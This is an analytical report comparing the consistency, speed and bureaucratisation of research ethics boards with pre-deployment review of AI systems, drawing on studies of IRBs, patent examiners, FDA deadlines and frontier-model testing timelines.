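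The two official exercises were also artificial, because the committees knew they were being compared and couldn't question the researchers. This probably inflated the number of concerns and may have affected the decisions. Nine committees asked for changes or more information on the herbal medicine and six refused it, while 15 asked for changes or more information on the sleep boxes and five refused them. Trace and Kolstoe found no clear reason in the minutes why similar discussions led to different decisions.

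Some of the changes reviewers request can do harm. In the Veterans Affairs study, 23 sites required sections of the consent form that did not apply. Five wanted physicians to sign a health-privacy form, although the researchers were not asking for information about the physicians' health. Twelve sites requested provisions that directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

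### Does the variation have a good reason?

Variation is noise only if it is unwanted, and some people defend it. Griffen Allen makes two arguments for it in Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* The first is that boards know their own populations. A board that mostly serves soldiers might give more weight to the risk of losing the ability to do strenuous exercise than a board that mostly serves elderly people, because the loss would change a soldier's life more. The second is that reasonable people disagree about ethics, so boards acting in good faith will sometimes disagree too. Allen doesn't defend differences that arise because a board doesn't know the rules or understates risks for money.

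The argument from local context makes a prediction. Boards in similar places should mostly agree, and where they disagree they should be able to point to a relevant local fact. The evidence doesn't fit this well:

- The three English committees belonged to the same health region and received identical applications, yet they split on seven of the 18.
- *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) examined 54 letters about 18 applications to three committees, apparently from the same experiment. The 2007 study found that consent was the most common subject and that community considerations were the least common.
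- Sixteen American boards reviewed a trial of ventilator settings for patients with failing lungs, as *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001) describes. One waived informed consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three allowed the researchers to enrol prisoners. Abbott and Grady (2011), who reviewed 43 empirical studies of ethics boards, include the finding that local factors did not explain the differences.

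Local context explains some decisions. State law varies, and *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* reports that one country refused to let any of its citizens take part in a study of the genetics of sepsis. That refusal may well have reflected national law or values. This explanation is harder to apply to Italy and Israel, where some centres got approval and others didn't, even though both countries had national guidance. A rule may not produce much consistency if each institution interprets it for itself.

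Robertson, a law professor, suggests some more ordinary explanations. American boards write many of their own detailed policies without a shared model, and on one question Robertson studied, some universities forbade exactly what others required. Their staff also come from very different backgrounds, including nursing, law and the ministry. After moving to the University of Arizona, Robertson learned that the board there considered it "undue influence" to tell people how much they would earn for taking part in a study, which another board had allowed for years. The difference probably doesn't arise because people in Arizona are more easily influenced by knowing their pay.

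Reasonable moral disagreement is a more convincing explanation. In the dispute over enrolling premature babies in a trial unless their parents opted out, the committees that refused thought parents should actively agree before researchers randomised their child's care. The researchers replied that both kinds of care were already commonly given without asking parents, and that requiring a signed form would make the sample less representative. They had also developed the trial with parents, who considered the opt-out appropriate. More careful reading would not necessarily have resolved the disagreement.

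Even so, the applicant and the babies' parents get only one committee's decision, and a computer booking system may have chosen that committee. If the disagreement is reasonable, that is a reason to settle the question openly and apply the answer to everyone, or to let committees differ and publish their reasons, rather than leave the result to chance. Allen favours the second approach and suggests that boards routinely review each other's decisions. Moral disagreement can't explain why boards required forms that did not apply, or why they noticed different gaps in the same information sheet.

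Reviewers who are forced to agree may do so by ignoring whatever is unusual about a case. Giving two boards the same checklist of signatures and required paragraphs can make their decisions perfectly consistent. This would raise kappa, the measure of agreement, but might make the review worse.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Boards can also agree on the wrong answer. Goldman and Katz (1982) sent three protocols to 32 boards at major American universities with medical colleges, and 22 boards took part. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. According to the summary in the National Academies' catalogue, the boards' judgments varied and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. The boards objected to the consent forms fairly consistently, but did not consistently identify what was wrong with them.

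The boards seem to agree closely if we count only whether they objected to the consent form, but they look much worse when judged on whether they found its actual deficiencies. The chair of one participating board replied that judging scientific design wasn't the board's job, and rejected the conclusion that boards needed more regulation to make them consistent. The first objection matters because two boards that disagree about what they should review will reach different decisions even if both are careful. But it doesn't explain why boards read consent forms inconsistently, since everyone agrees that reviewing those forms is part of the job.

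In the mid-1990s, a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments re-examined 125 real studies that government departments had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. At least two people read the documents for each study and rated its ethical problems from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). They gave 14% of the studies a 4 or 5, and all of those carried more than minimal risk. One common problem was a consent form that suggested patients might benefit from an experimental drug when this was very unlikely. The new reviewers worked only from documents, so they may have missed good answers the researchers could have given to their concerns. Still, approval alone had not shown that these studies were sound.

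### What is known about AI reviewers

Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on pre-deployment review of AI, in which separate teams each decide whether to release the same product or use case. The closest evidence doesn't measure whether teams reach the same decision.

The best data on how consistently AI experts judge the same material come from academic publishing. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice sent a sample of submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Since each accepted about 26% of the papers, chance alone would have produced disagreement on about 39%. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.33, close to the figure for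 the English ethics committees.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports on the 2021 repeat of the experiment. The two committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, so decisions were no less consistent than before, although the conference had grown more than fivefold. That is mildly encouraging for anyone whose caseload is growing, but NeurIPS also recruited thousands more reviewers, which most AI review teams can't do. Conference review is also a different task, because it picks the best papers for a limited programme, and a mistake usually means a good paper appears somewhere else a few months later.

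There is less evidence on risk tiers. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk systems, so companies have to decide whether theirs qualify. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI tried this on 106 business systems, using a draft of the law that differs from the final version. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not give a clear answer for the remaining 40%. One would expect two reviewers to disagree on those unclear cases, but appliedAI gave only one classification for each system, so the study doesn't show how often they would.

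American agencies made the same sort of decision when they ruled that 110 uses in the 2025 inventory were not high-impact after all. Some or all of those decisions may be right, but without a second opinion on a sample of them, outsiders can't tell whether another agency would have decided the same way. The chairs disagreed about a skin test even though they were working with a better-established definition.

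In New York City, two public bodies checked the same companies' use of AI, though after release. A city law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The city's enforcement agency looked at 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. State auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential instances, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The gap probably has more to do with how thoroughly each body looked, since it is too large to be a matter of taste. Disagreement between reviewers can therefore be the first visible sign of rubber-stamping.

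Government institutes have tested the same frontier models together, but they produced joint results, so there are no independent results to compare for agreement. In 2025, institutes from Singapore, Japan, the UK and several other countries tested two models in ten languages. Both humans and an AI model graded the answers, and the institutes found that the AI grader's reliability varied. A later exercise tested AI agents for problems such as leaking sensitive information. Its main purpose was to find problems in the testing methods, and the teams divided the work among themselves.

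It would be better to compare two institutes that test the same model separately. This may already happen. In some safety reports, developers credit several vulnerabilities to the UK institute and none to CAISI, but we can't tell from this whether the two disagreed, because some findings may be confidential. The reports also don't include either institute's view on whether the model should be released.

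Teams testing frontier AI models can also disagree because they have different evidence. Two ethics boards reviewing the same study read the same protocol, but two teams testing the same model may give it different tools, instructions and numbers of attempts, and so observe different abilities before they judge whether those abilities are dangerous. A study of their agreement would need to separate the measurements from the judgments, for example by giving both teams the same test results and asking each for a recommendation.

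Consistency is harder to measure for use cases because local context justifies variation much better here than it did for the English committees. Two hospitals could rightly reach opposite decisions on the same record-summarising software if doctors checked the summaries in only one of them, so comparing their decisions would reveal little about noise. To measure noise, two reviewers would have to judge the same installation with the same facts.

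Even a small experiment of this kind would improve on the existing evidence. If Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team sent a tenth of its 450 yearly submissions to a second group of reviewers who didn't know the first decision, it would have about 45 pairs of decisions, two and a half times as many applications as in the English experiment. If the groups disagreed on a quarter of them, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell whether the outcome depends heavily on who reviews the case, but not to detect a small improvement from one year to the next.

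## How long does review take, and does haste change the decision?

At the American universities that publish their figures, ethics boards take from under a week to about ten weeks to decide on a typical new study. The researcher or some other office has the file for much of that time. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether ethics boards decide differently when short of time. The best evidence comes from patent examiners, who approve more applications when they have less time, probably including some they should have refused.

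### Review times in 2025 and 2026

Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) covers 122 new studies on which its board reached a decision in the third quarter of 2026. The median full-board review took 22 days, which describes a typical case well but doesn't show how long the slow ones took. Three quarters took 41 days or less, and the slowest took 109. These figures cover only nine full-board reviews, so one or two difficult studies could change them a lot.

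The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *IRB Annual Dashboard 2025* and the University of Michigan's *U-M HRPP Metrics* (2025) report longer times. The table gives the median days from submission to decision for new studies. The Michigan figures are averages of four quarterly medians.

| University and period | Full board | Expedited | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, third quarter of 2026 | 22 | 5 | 7 |
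| Mount Sinai, 2025 | 73 | 45 | not given |
| Michigan, medical boards, year to June 2025 | 57 | 27 | 14 |
| Michigan, health and behavioural sciences, year to June 2025 | 55 | 33 | 10.5 |

A few very slow reviews raise an average much more than a median. Full-board review at Mount Sinai took an average of 93 days in 2025, 20 more than the median. That June, two very slow studies raised one of the monthly figures from 50 days to 80, according to a report by the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai (2025).

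Complaints about ethics boards tend to come from the slowest reviews. When Boston University surveyed its researchers about 92 protocols in the first half of 2026, they considered the review time acceptable for 91% of them. The Institute for Progress, however, describes a rare-disease study that took two and a half years to get approval, although it used only stored samples. The researchers had to work through their university's own "IRB writer", and six months passed before there was a first draft. The think tank collected such cases to argue for reform, so they don't show how common long delays are. But researchers can't know in advance whether their review will be a slow one, so they have to plan for the possibility.

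Delay can also hurt patients. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a trial of heart-attack treatments published in 1988, caused several thousand deaths. Any such estimate depends on how quickly doctors would have adopted the treatments if the results had come sooner. Still, a delay of a few months can harm many patients when a treatment works and the disease is common.

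Boston's board may not be three times as fast as Mount Sinai's, because the two institutions review different studies and the figures depend on when timing starts and stops. The University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics* (2026) describes two measures of review time. One followed the definition used by the national body that accredits ethics programmes. The other covered the whole process as researchers experience it, including preliminary checks and time with other university offices. The accreditor has since changed its definition to match Minnesota's fuller measure, and now counts from submission until the applicant has met every condition for approval. Minnesota will compare itself against the new definition starting with its 2026 data, so its official times could rise even if researchers wait no longer than before.

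Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2025) measures time to first review and time to approval separately. Full-board studies usually got their first review within about two weeks, but approval could take more than a month, so the first figure alone would make a board look faster than it is.

Michigan's figures show no clear sign that boards are steadily getting slower. At its medical boards, the median for full-board review fell from about 64 days in the 2019 fiscal year to 39 in 2024, then rose to 57 in 2025. Expedited reviews there fell from 49 days to 27 between 2019 and 2025. At the health and behavioural sciences board, expedited reviews rose from 17 days in 2021 to 33 in 2025. That board's full reviews jumped to about 158 days in 2022 and dropped to 62 the next year, so one year's figure from one board is weak evidence of a trend.

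### Where the time goes

Boston University counts the days each study spends in the board's office separately from the days it spends with the researcher. A typical study spends nearly all of its review time with the board, but the slowest full-board study spent 56 days with the board and 53 with the researcher. The slowest expedited study took 108 days, and since no expedited study was with the board for more than 40, the researcher must have had this one for at least 68.

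At Mount Sinai, the average full-board study in 2025 spent 44 days with the ethics office and 49 with others, including the study team, the sponsor and other internal reviewers. Even if the ethics office had done its part instantly, researchers might still have waited seven weeks. Some of those 49 days probably result from the ethics review, though, because researchers need time to answer the board's questions.

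None of these measurements includes the time it takes to prepare an application. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, measured that as well, for a study in which nurses at 14 hospitals recorded everyday failures in how their wards ran. The coordinating centre sent every hospital a ready-made application on the same day. The local teams took an average of 45 working days to submit it, the boards took 14 to approve it, and the teams took another 30 to start work. Board review therefore took about 16% of the total time.

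This probably understates how much boards usually contribute to delay. The study carried little risk, and no board asked for revisions. The coordinating centre had also planned for the hospitals to start in three waves, so some had no reason to hurry. Two hospitals were busy with work such as accreditation visits, and without them the average time to submission drops to 33 working days. Patel and colleagues also suspect that unclear definitions and differing readings of the rules slowed the submissions down. If so, the review system caused some of the delay before any board had seen the study.

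A lighter tier of review isn't always faster. Larson, Bratts, Zwanziger and Stone (2004) surveyed 68 American hospitals that had taken part in one study of working conditions in intensive care. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports that expedited review took a median of 30 days, compared with 25 for full-board review. Approval times ranged from 1 to 303 days.

Marjorie Speers, who then ran the accrediting body, suggested that some hospitals had too few people doing expedited reviews, and that a reviewer working alone may be less confident about deciding than a full board would be. A single reviewer can also keep putting a file off, while a board meeting has a fixed date. The comparison is imperfect because different hospitals chose different tiers, and those that used the full board may simply have been faster at everything. But a similar pattern appeared within a single institution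 in 2026, when Boston University's exempt studies, which should need the least scrutiny, took a median of two days longer than its expedited ones.

So moving a case to a lower tier saves expert time but may not save the applicant any. An organisation that wants faster decisions has to find out where its cases are waiting, and the cause may be a shortage of staff in the tier that is supposed to be quick.

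### Why a few more cases can mean a much longer wait

Review times can get much worse without anyone working more slowly. Suppose a team can finish 10 cases a week on average. The simplest standard model of a queue, called M/M/1, makes these assumptions:

- Cases arrive at random, independently of each other, at a constant average rate.
- The time each review takes is also random and follows an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones.
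- One team handles the cases one at a time, in order of arrival.
- Nobody withdraws a case, and the system has been running long enough to settle down.

Under these assumptions, the average time from arrival to decision, in weeks, is:

1 ÷ (cases the team can finish per week − cases that arrive per week)

If reviewers can handle 10 cases a week and 8 arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 ÷ (10 − 8), or half a week. If 9.5 arrive, an increase of 19%, the average is 1 ÷ (10 − 9.5), or two weeks, which is four times as long.

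| New cases per week | Average time to decision | Average number of cases on hand |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |
| 12 | keeps rising | grows by about 2 a week |

This happens because a team can't save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one. With 8 arrivals it has enough slack to clear the backlog from a bad week quickly, but with 9.5 it has so little that the next bad week often comes before it has recovered from the last.

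Real reviews usually vary less than those in the model. If every case took the same amount of work, the average time would be shorter, but it would still more than triple, from 0.3 weeks with 8 arrivals to just over one week with 9.5. A board that meets once a month adds a further wait, even when it has few cases.

Mount Sinai's expedited reviews may show the same effect in reverse. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of new studies approved this way fell by 7%, from 828 to 773, while the median time they spent with the ethics office halved, from 40 days to 20. If the office was near its limit, the small drop in work could have shortened the time that much, but new staff or a better procedure could also explain it.

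If 12 cases arrive each week and the team can finish only 10, the backlog grows by about 100 cases a year and the average wait keeps rising. A team with 40 reviewer-hours a week spends 4 hours on each case at that rate, and could keep up with arrivals by cutting this to 3 hours 20 minutes.

Even if the team's capacity exactly equalled its arrivals, the queue would keep getting longer, because the team would have no slack to recover from random bad weeks. To get the average time back down to half a week, it would need to be able to finish 14 cases a week. That leaves about 2 hours 51 minutes for each, 29% less than before. A manager who promises applicants the old turnaround time without hiring anyone has in effect decided to cut the time spent on each case by that much, perhaps without realising it.

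### Ethics boards in a hurry

In the 1990s, many American ethics boards had to make cuts of this kind. The US health department's inspector general's office visited six academic health centres for its report *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform* (1998). The number of first reviews at these centres had risen by an average of 42% in five years, and some centres were handling more than 2,000 protocols. Staffing and budgets at many boards had stayed the same. One board was receiving about 200 reports a month of harm or suspected harm to participants.

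At these centres, a typical recent meeting lasted about two and a half hours. The average agenda had 18 first reviews, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of harm. That is 91 items, or about 1 minute 40 seconds each. Even if members had spent the whole meeting on first reviews, each review would have got a little over eight minutes. The inspector general also cites a 1996 GAO report, which found that some boards may spend only one or two minutes on a study.

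Review takes longer than the discussion at a meeting, because members read protocols beforehand. Many boards assigned each protocol to particular members, who studied it and summarised it for the rest. But at some boards there was little or no discussion unless one of those members raised a concern, so the decision could depend on whether one or two busy people had read the protocol carefully.

Yearly re-reviews got even less attention. At one meeting, the board approved several re-reviews and amendments in the last 15 minutes. One member described checking the summaries during the meeting for patient deaths, and generally asking no questions if there were none.

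This is good evidence that boards were rushed, but weak evidence that rushing made their decisions worse. The inspector general's staff interviewed people from about 75 boards and attended meetings, but did not audit individual boards or re-examine protocols. The report explicitly does not claim widespread harm to participants. A stronger study would compare the same board's decisions on similar protocols when its agenda is short and when it is long. Researchers have done something close to that with patents.

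### Patent examiners with less time

The US Patent Office sets how many hours an examiner should spend on each application, and reduces them when the examiner is promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these reductions to study how time affects decisions. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at GS-7, a junior civil service grade, and 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

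Frakes and Wasserman analysed more than a million patent applications that about 9,000 examiners had decided by mid-2012. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so the results can't be explained by lenient examiners being promoted more often. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field, so senior examiners were not just getting the best ones.

The examiners granted a larger share of applications after each promotion. Between grades GS-7 and GS-14, as their time per application fell by about half, their grant rate rose by 18.6 percentage points, or 10.3 points after adjusting for years of experience. Both increases are large relative to the overall grant rate of 68% in the study.

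With less time, the examiners found a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less. They were also less likely to reject an invention as obvious, an objection that takes a lot of time because the examiner has to piece it together from several sources.

The extra approvals may have been correct, since junior examiners might have been too strict. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. The less time American examiners were given, the less often the inventions they approved also won patents abroad. This suggests that at least some of the extra patents were mistakes.

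Besides changing review time, the last two promotions give examiners the authority to sign off on their own work, first in part and then fully. Weaker supervision could therefore explain some of the rise in grant rates at those steps. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which brought no such authority.

Each promotion cuts an examiner's time by 10% to 15%, slightly less than the cut from 4 hours to 3 hours 20 minutes in the queue example. Each promotion also raised grant rates by one to four percentage points. A board that handles 100 cases a year could not notice a change that small in its own approval rate, even if it happened several times in a decade.

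The patent results may not apply to ethics boards, because the law sets opposite defaults for the two kinds of reviewer. A patent examiner who can't explain why an application fails has to grant it, so running out of time favours the applicant. An American ethics board has to find that a study meets the criteria before approving it. A hurried board could therefore send a protocol back with questions and seem stricter than it is.

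A board's usual practice may matter more than the legal default. At the boards where nobody discussed a study unless an assigned member objected, approval was the default whatever the regulations required. The default in practice may matter for AI review too. If a product launches unless a reviewer finds a problem by the deadline, cutting the reviewer's time will probably lead to more launches. If it can't launch until a reviewer has signed, the cut may lead to more delays, or to reviewers signing documents they haven't read.

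### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Drug regulators work with deadlines as well as heavy workloads, and the harm from a bad approval can show up later in patients. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire staff, and the agency has target times for its decisions. From 1997, the targets were six months for the most important new drugs and ten months for most others.

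In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency's drug centre, also said the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times are an unusual group, and the difference in safety problems may be due more to the drugs themselves than to haste.

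Carpenter acknowledged mistakes that the FDA had found but argued that the agency's own records also had errors. According to the corrected figures in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the FDA approved 88 drugs near its deadlines between 1993 and 2005, and 15% of them later had severe safety problems. Carpenter maintained that the original conclusion still held. But 15% of 88 is only about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result noticeably.

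Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the question again over a longer period and with more measures of harm, including withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They found that decisions piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had higher rates of later problems. Data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested a reason. The agency settles the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks in the final stage of a review, and this work may suffer when a deadline is close. If that is right, the usual mistake is to approve a drug with inadequate warnings rather than one the agency should have refused.

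Nardinelli challenged the 2008 study, and Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later disputed the 2012 analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. In both studies, drugs approved at the deadline could be riskier even if nobody rushed, because reviewers probably finish easy cases early and argue about hard ones until the last moment. Carpenter and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching similar drugs, but they could match only on characteristics they could observe.

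*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals surged in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, though these dates have no legal force. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, according to a summary by Cohen and colleagues, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially those regulators had rushed the most.

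This avoids part of the problem with the earlier studies, because a drug isn't more dangerous just because its review ends near Christmas. But regulators still choose which files to push through in December, and they might choose differently in March. Overall, the drug evidence makes it plausible that haste leads to worse approvals, but it is weaker than the patent evidence, where applications were randomly assigned and the same examiners made decisions both when they had more time and when they had less.

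Review can be made faster without being made less careful. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from the innovation policy think tank ITIF, summarises research in which changes at the FDA sped up approval without making drugs less safe. If a file spends most of its time waiting, an organisation can cut weeks from the process and still give the reviewer as long to read it. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that deadlines could do more good than harm, since patients get useful drugs sooner.

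### How long testers get with frontier models

Frontier AI developers set their own launch dates, and testing has to fit around them. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate some of its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and was confident in its methods.

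Extra staff and automation could shorten some of the review without making it less thorough. Standard tests are easy to automate, and ten testers working for six days put in as many hours as one tester working for sixty. But testers often have to see how a model fails before they know what to try next, and developers need time to fix a problem and test the fix. Those steps can't be shortened nearly as much. If a serious problem takes two months to find, a team with one week will probably miss it, however efficient it is.

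By 2026 the government was also affecting the timetable, through the federal framework's 30-day access window and the staggered launch of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that officials approved access to that model customer by customer. Under this arrangement the developer has to wait for officials to decide, whereas a fixed launch date means the model is released even if testers run out of time. The developer therefore has a strong reason to press officials for a quick answer.

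Developers can also stop a release themselves. OpenAI did so in September 2026, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a cancellation. But one cancelled release doesn't show whether testers usually have enough time, because the problems they miss don't lead to cancellations.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot that could give outsiders more time. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will work from a secure environment on OpenAI's premises to examine its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. An outside group that receives a finished model shortly before launch has little time to test it. Assessors already inside the company could learn how its systems work in advance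 and begin testing while a model is still in development.

Whether they can do this depends on the access they get. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Each organisation must agree the scope of its work with OpenAI. The company can also redact confidential information and ask to delay publication, so the public might learn of a problem only after the model is in use.

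AI developers don't seem to publish anything like Boston University's quarterly table. A useful version would list, for each model, the dates when outside testers first got access, when they got the version that was eventually released, and when the model launched. It would also list the hours experts spent on the model before launch, because testers with a month of access may spend most of it on another model.

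## How does review turn into paperwork?

Reviewers can have enough time and still spend it on the wrong things. Critics of American ethics boards think this happened after about 1998, when universities became afraid of federal inspectors and boards put their effort into records that an inspector could check. Good evidence shows that boards hired many more staff and documented much more. The evidence that this reduced their attention to harm is weaker, partly because they were already concentrating on consent forms in the 1970s.

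### From research deaths to compliance offices

Until the late 1990s, a typical American ethics board was a committee of unpaid academics with one clerical assistant. In *Regulating Human Research*, Babb calls this period the "era of approximate compliance", because members took ethics seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the regulations.

The deaths of two research participants helped to end a period of lighter federal oversight. Nicole Wan died in 1996 of an accidental overdose of lidocaine, an anaesthetic, in a University of Rochester study. Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, and investigators found that the researchers had not fully explained the known risks. Federal officials had already started to act by then. Between 1998 and 2002 the health department suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities, including Duke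 and Johns Hopkins, according to the Institute for Progress.

Universities also had more funding to lose each year. The budget of the National Institutes of Health doubled from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. *Regulating Creativity* (Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues, 2007) describes universities turning to that money for their general running costs.

Babb explains why fear of inspectors made boards more careful about records rather than about danger. The federal office that oversees boards has no authority to set formal precedents, so its inspectors mainly check procedure: whether a properly constituted board made each decision, considered the required criteria and followed its own policies. The board has to prove all this with documents. Kristina Borror, who ran the office's compliance division, said in *Common compliance problems* (2004), a trade report, "If you don't document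 it, you can't show you did it." A board that argued about a drug's dangers for an hour but kept thin minutes could therefore be in more trouble than one that hardly discussed them but recorded the right findings.

Universities responded by adopting the most cautious reading of the rules and hiring specialists to apply it. By 2007, more than half of the respondents to a survey of the field worked in offices with at least three full-time staff. Another survey that year put the median cost of running a board at an academic medical centre at $781,224 a year, most of it for salaries. The staff took over many decisions, such as whether a study was exempt and how a researcher should change a protocol before the board saw it. Staff approved Babb's own research for the book as exempt without a committee discussing it, and Babb based the consent form on their template.

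This caution slowed research down, so from the mid-2000s the offices tried to work faster, mostly by standardising the process and moving still more decisions from academics to administrators. Babb lists "goal displacement" among the unintended results, meaning that following the procedure replaces the purpose it was meant to serve.

Babb draws on documents, three years on Boston College's board, and interviews with more than 50 people, most of them current or former board administrators. Many of the interviewees had worked in the offices, so this is good evidence of why the offices grew, but not of whether boards became worse at judging risk. Testing that would require comparing boards' decisions on similar studies before and after the change. Babb doesn't treat the growth of bureaucracy as simply bad, because volunteers rarely have time to master the rules.

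When Babb visited, the federal office had 22 employees responsible for more than 10,000 boards in the United States and abroad. *Outrage of the Month* (Carome, 2017), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that enforcement later fell sharply. The record-keeping continued anyway. An inspection was unlikely, but failing one could be very expensive, and by then the administrators had become a profession with its own standards and accreditation. Fewer inspections would probably not be enough to reverse the change.

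### What the inspectors cited

Inspectors looked for more than missing paperwork. In *OHRP Compliance Oversight Letters*, Weil, Rooney and colleagues (2010) counted the problems that the federal office had cited in its letters to institutions. Several of these researchers worked in the office's compliance division. They found 762 citations between August 2002 and August 2007, compared with 1,120 in an earlier count covering October 1998 to June 2002.

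| Subject of the citation | 1998–2002 | 2002–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent documents and process | 27% | 34% |
| First review of a study | 25% | 20% |
| Board's written procedures | 8% | 15% |
| Yearly re-review | 10% | 5% |

Some of the consent problems were serious. Almost a quarter of the consent citations in the later period were for forms that didn't adequately describe the study's risks. In 19 cases, researchers had studied people without valid consent or a proper waiver from the board.

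Nearly two-thirds of the later citations about first reviews were for failing to apply the federal approval criteria, such as minimising risk. The inspectors worked mostly from documents, so a citation could mean either that the board had ignored a risk or that it had discussed the risk without writing down its conclusion.

Citations for inadequate written procedures rose from 88 to 113 while the total fell by almost a third, which fits Babb's account better. Most of these institutions came to the inspectors' attention because someone had reported a problem, so the figures don't describe typical boards.

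Inspections still have this limitation, according to Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*. The funder calls them a box-checking exercise and argues that a board could pass one while approving studies that put patients at unreasonable risk. The Institute for Progress agrees about the problem, but it wants to let researchers choose their board, whereas Arnold Ventures wants stronger federal oversight. Neither organisation tested the claim by re-examining a sample of boards' decisions.

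### More kinds of research to review

Boards also began to review more kinds of research. Haggerty (2004) named this trend in *Ethics Creep*, using the title phrase to describe how Canadian review was both expanding and becoming more bureaucratic. The article is an analysis by someone who had served on a Canadian board, and it does not measure how far review had spread. Guta, Nixon and Wilson (2013) reply in *Resisting the seduction of "ethics creep"* that ethics review is more complex and contradictory than the phrase suggests.

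In the United States, much social science and humanities research came under review without any new rule. Babb says institutions reinterpreted the existing ones during the crackdown. Bledsoe and colleagues add that the federal office turned its solution to each new problem into guidance for everyone. By 2006, one Tennessee school district was applying ethics-board requirements even to kindergarten science fairs. Bledsoe and colleagues draw mostly on their own experience at Northwestern University, where several had sat on the board or worked for it, and they were plainly unhappy with the system. They acknowledge, though, that board members sometimes spotted risks that researchers had overlooked.

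Requiring ethics boards to review more kinds of research could gradually turn review into a checklist exercise, even without inspectors. If most of the added cases are harmless interviews, a conscientious reviewer will find little danger in them and will mostly be left to comment on the wording of the form. An AI review team could develop the same habit if it had to examine every internal chatbot as well as the system that decides insurance claims.

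### What boards talk about

The most direct evidence of what boards pay attention to comes from recordings of their meetings. *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2012) draws on recordings of 20 meetings at ten leading American medical centres between 2006 and 2009, in which boards reviewed 104 protocols. For each protocol, the researchers identified the relevant federal approval criteria that the application had not adequately covered, and checked whether anyone at the meeting raised them.

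| Criterion | Reviews where the application left a gap | Gaps the board never mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Risks compared with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring data for signs of harm | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protecting vulnerable participants | 55 | 7 (13%) |

Boards discussed consent in 102 of the 104 reviews (98%), and asked questions or requested changes about it in 92. But in half of all the reviews, neither the application nor the meeting dealt properly with whether the study's benefits justified its risks. The 98% is not directly comparable with the percentages in the table, because it covers every protocol and the table covers only those with a gap.

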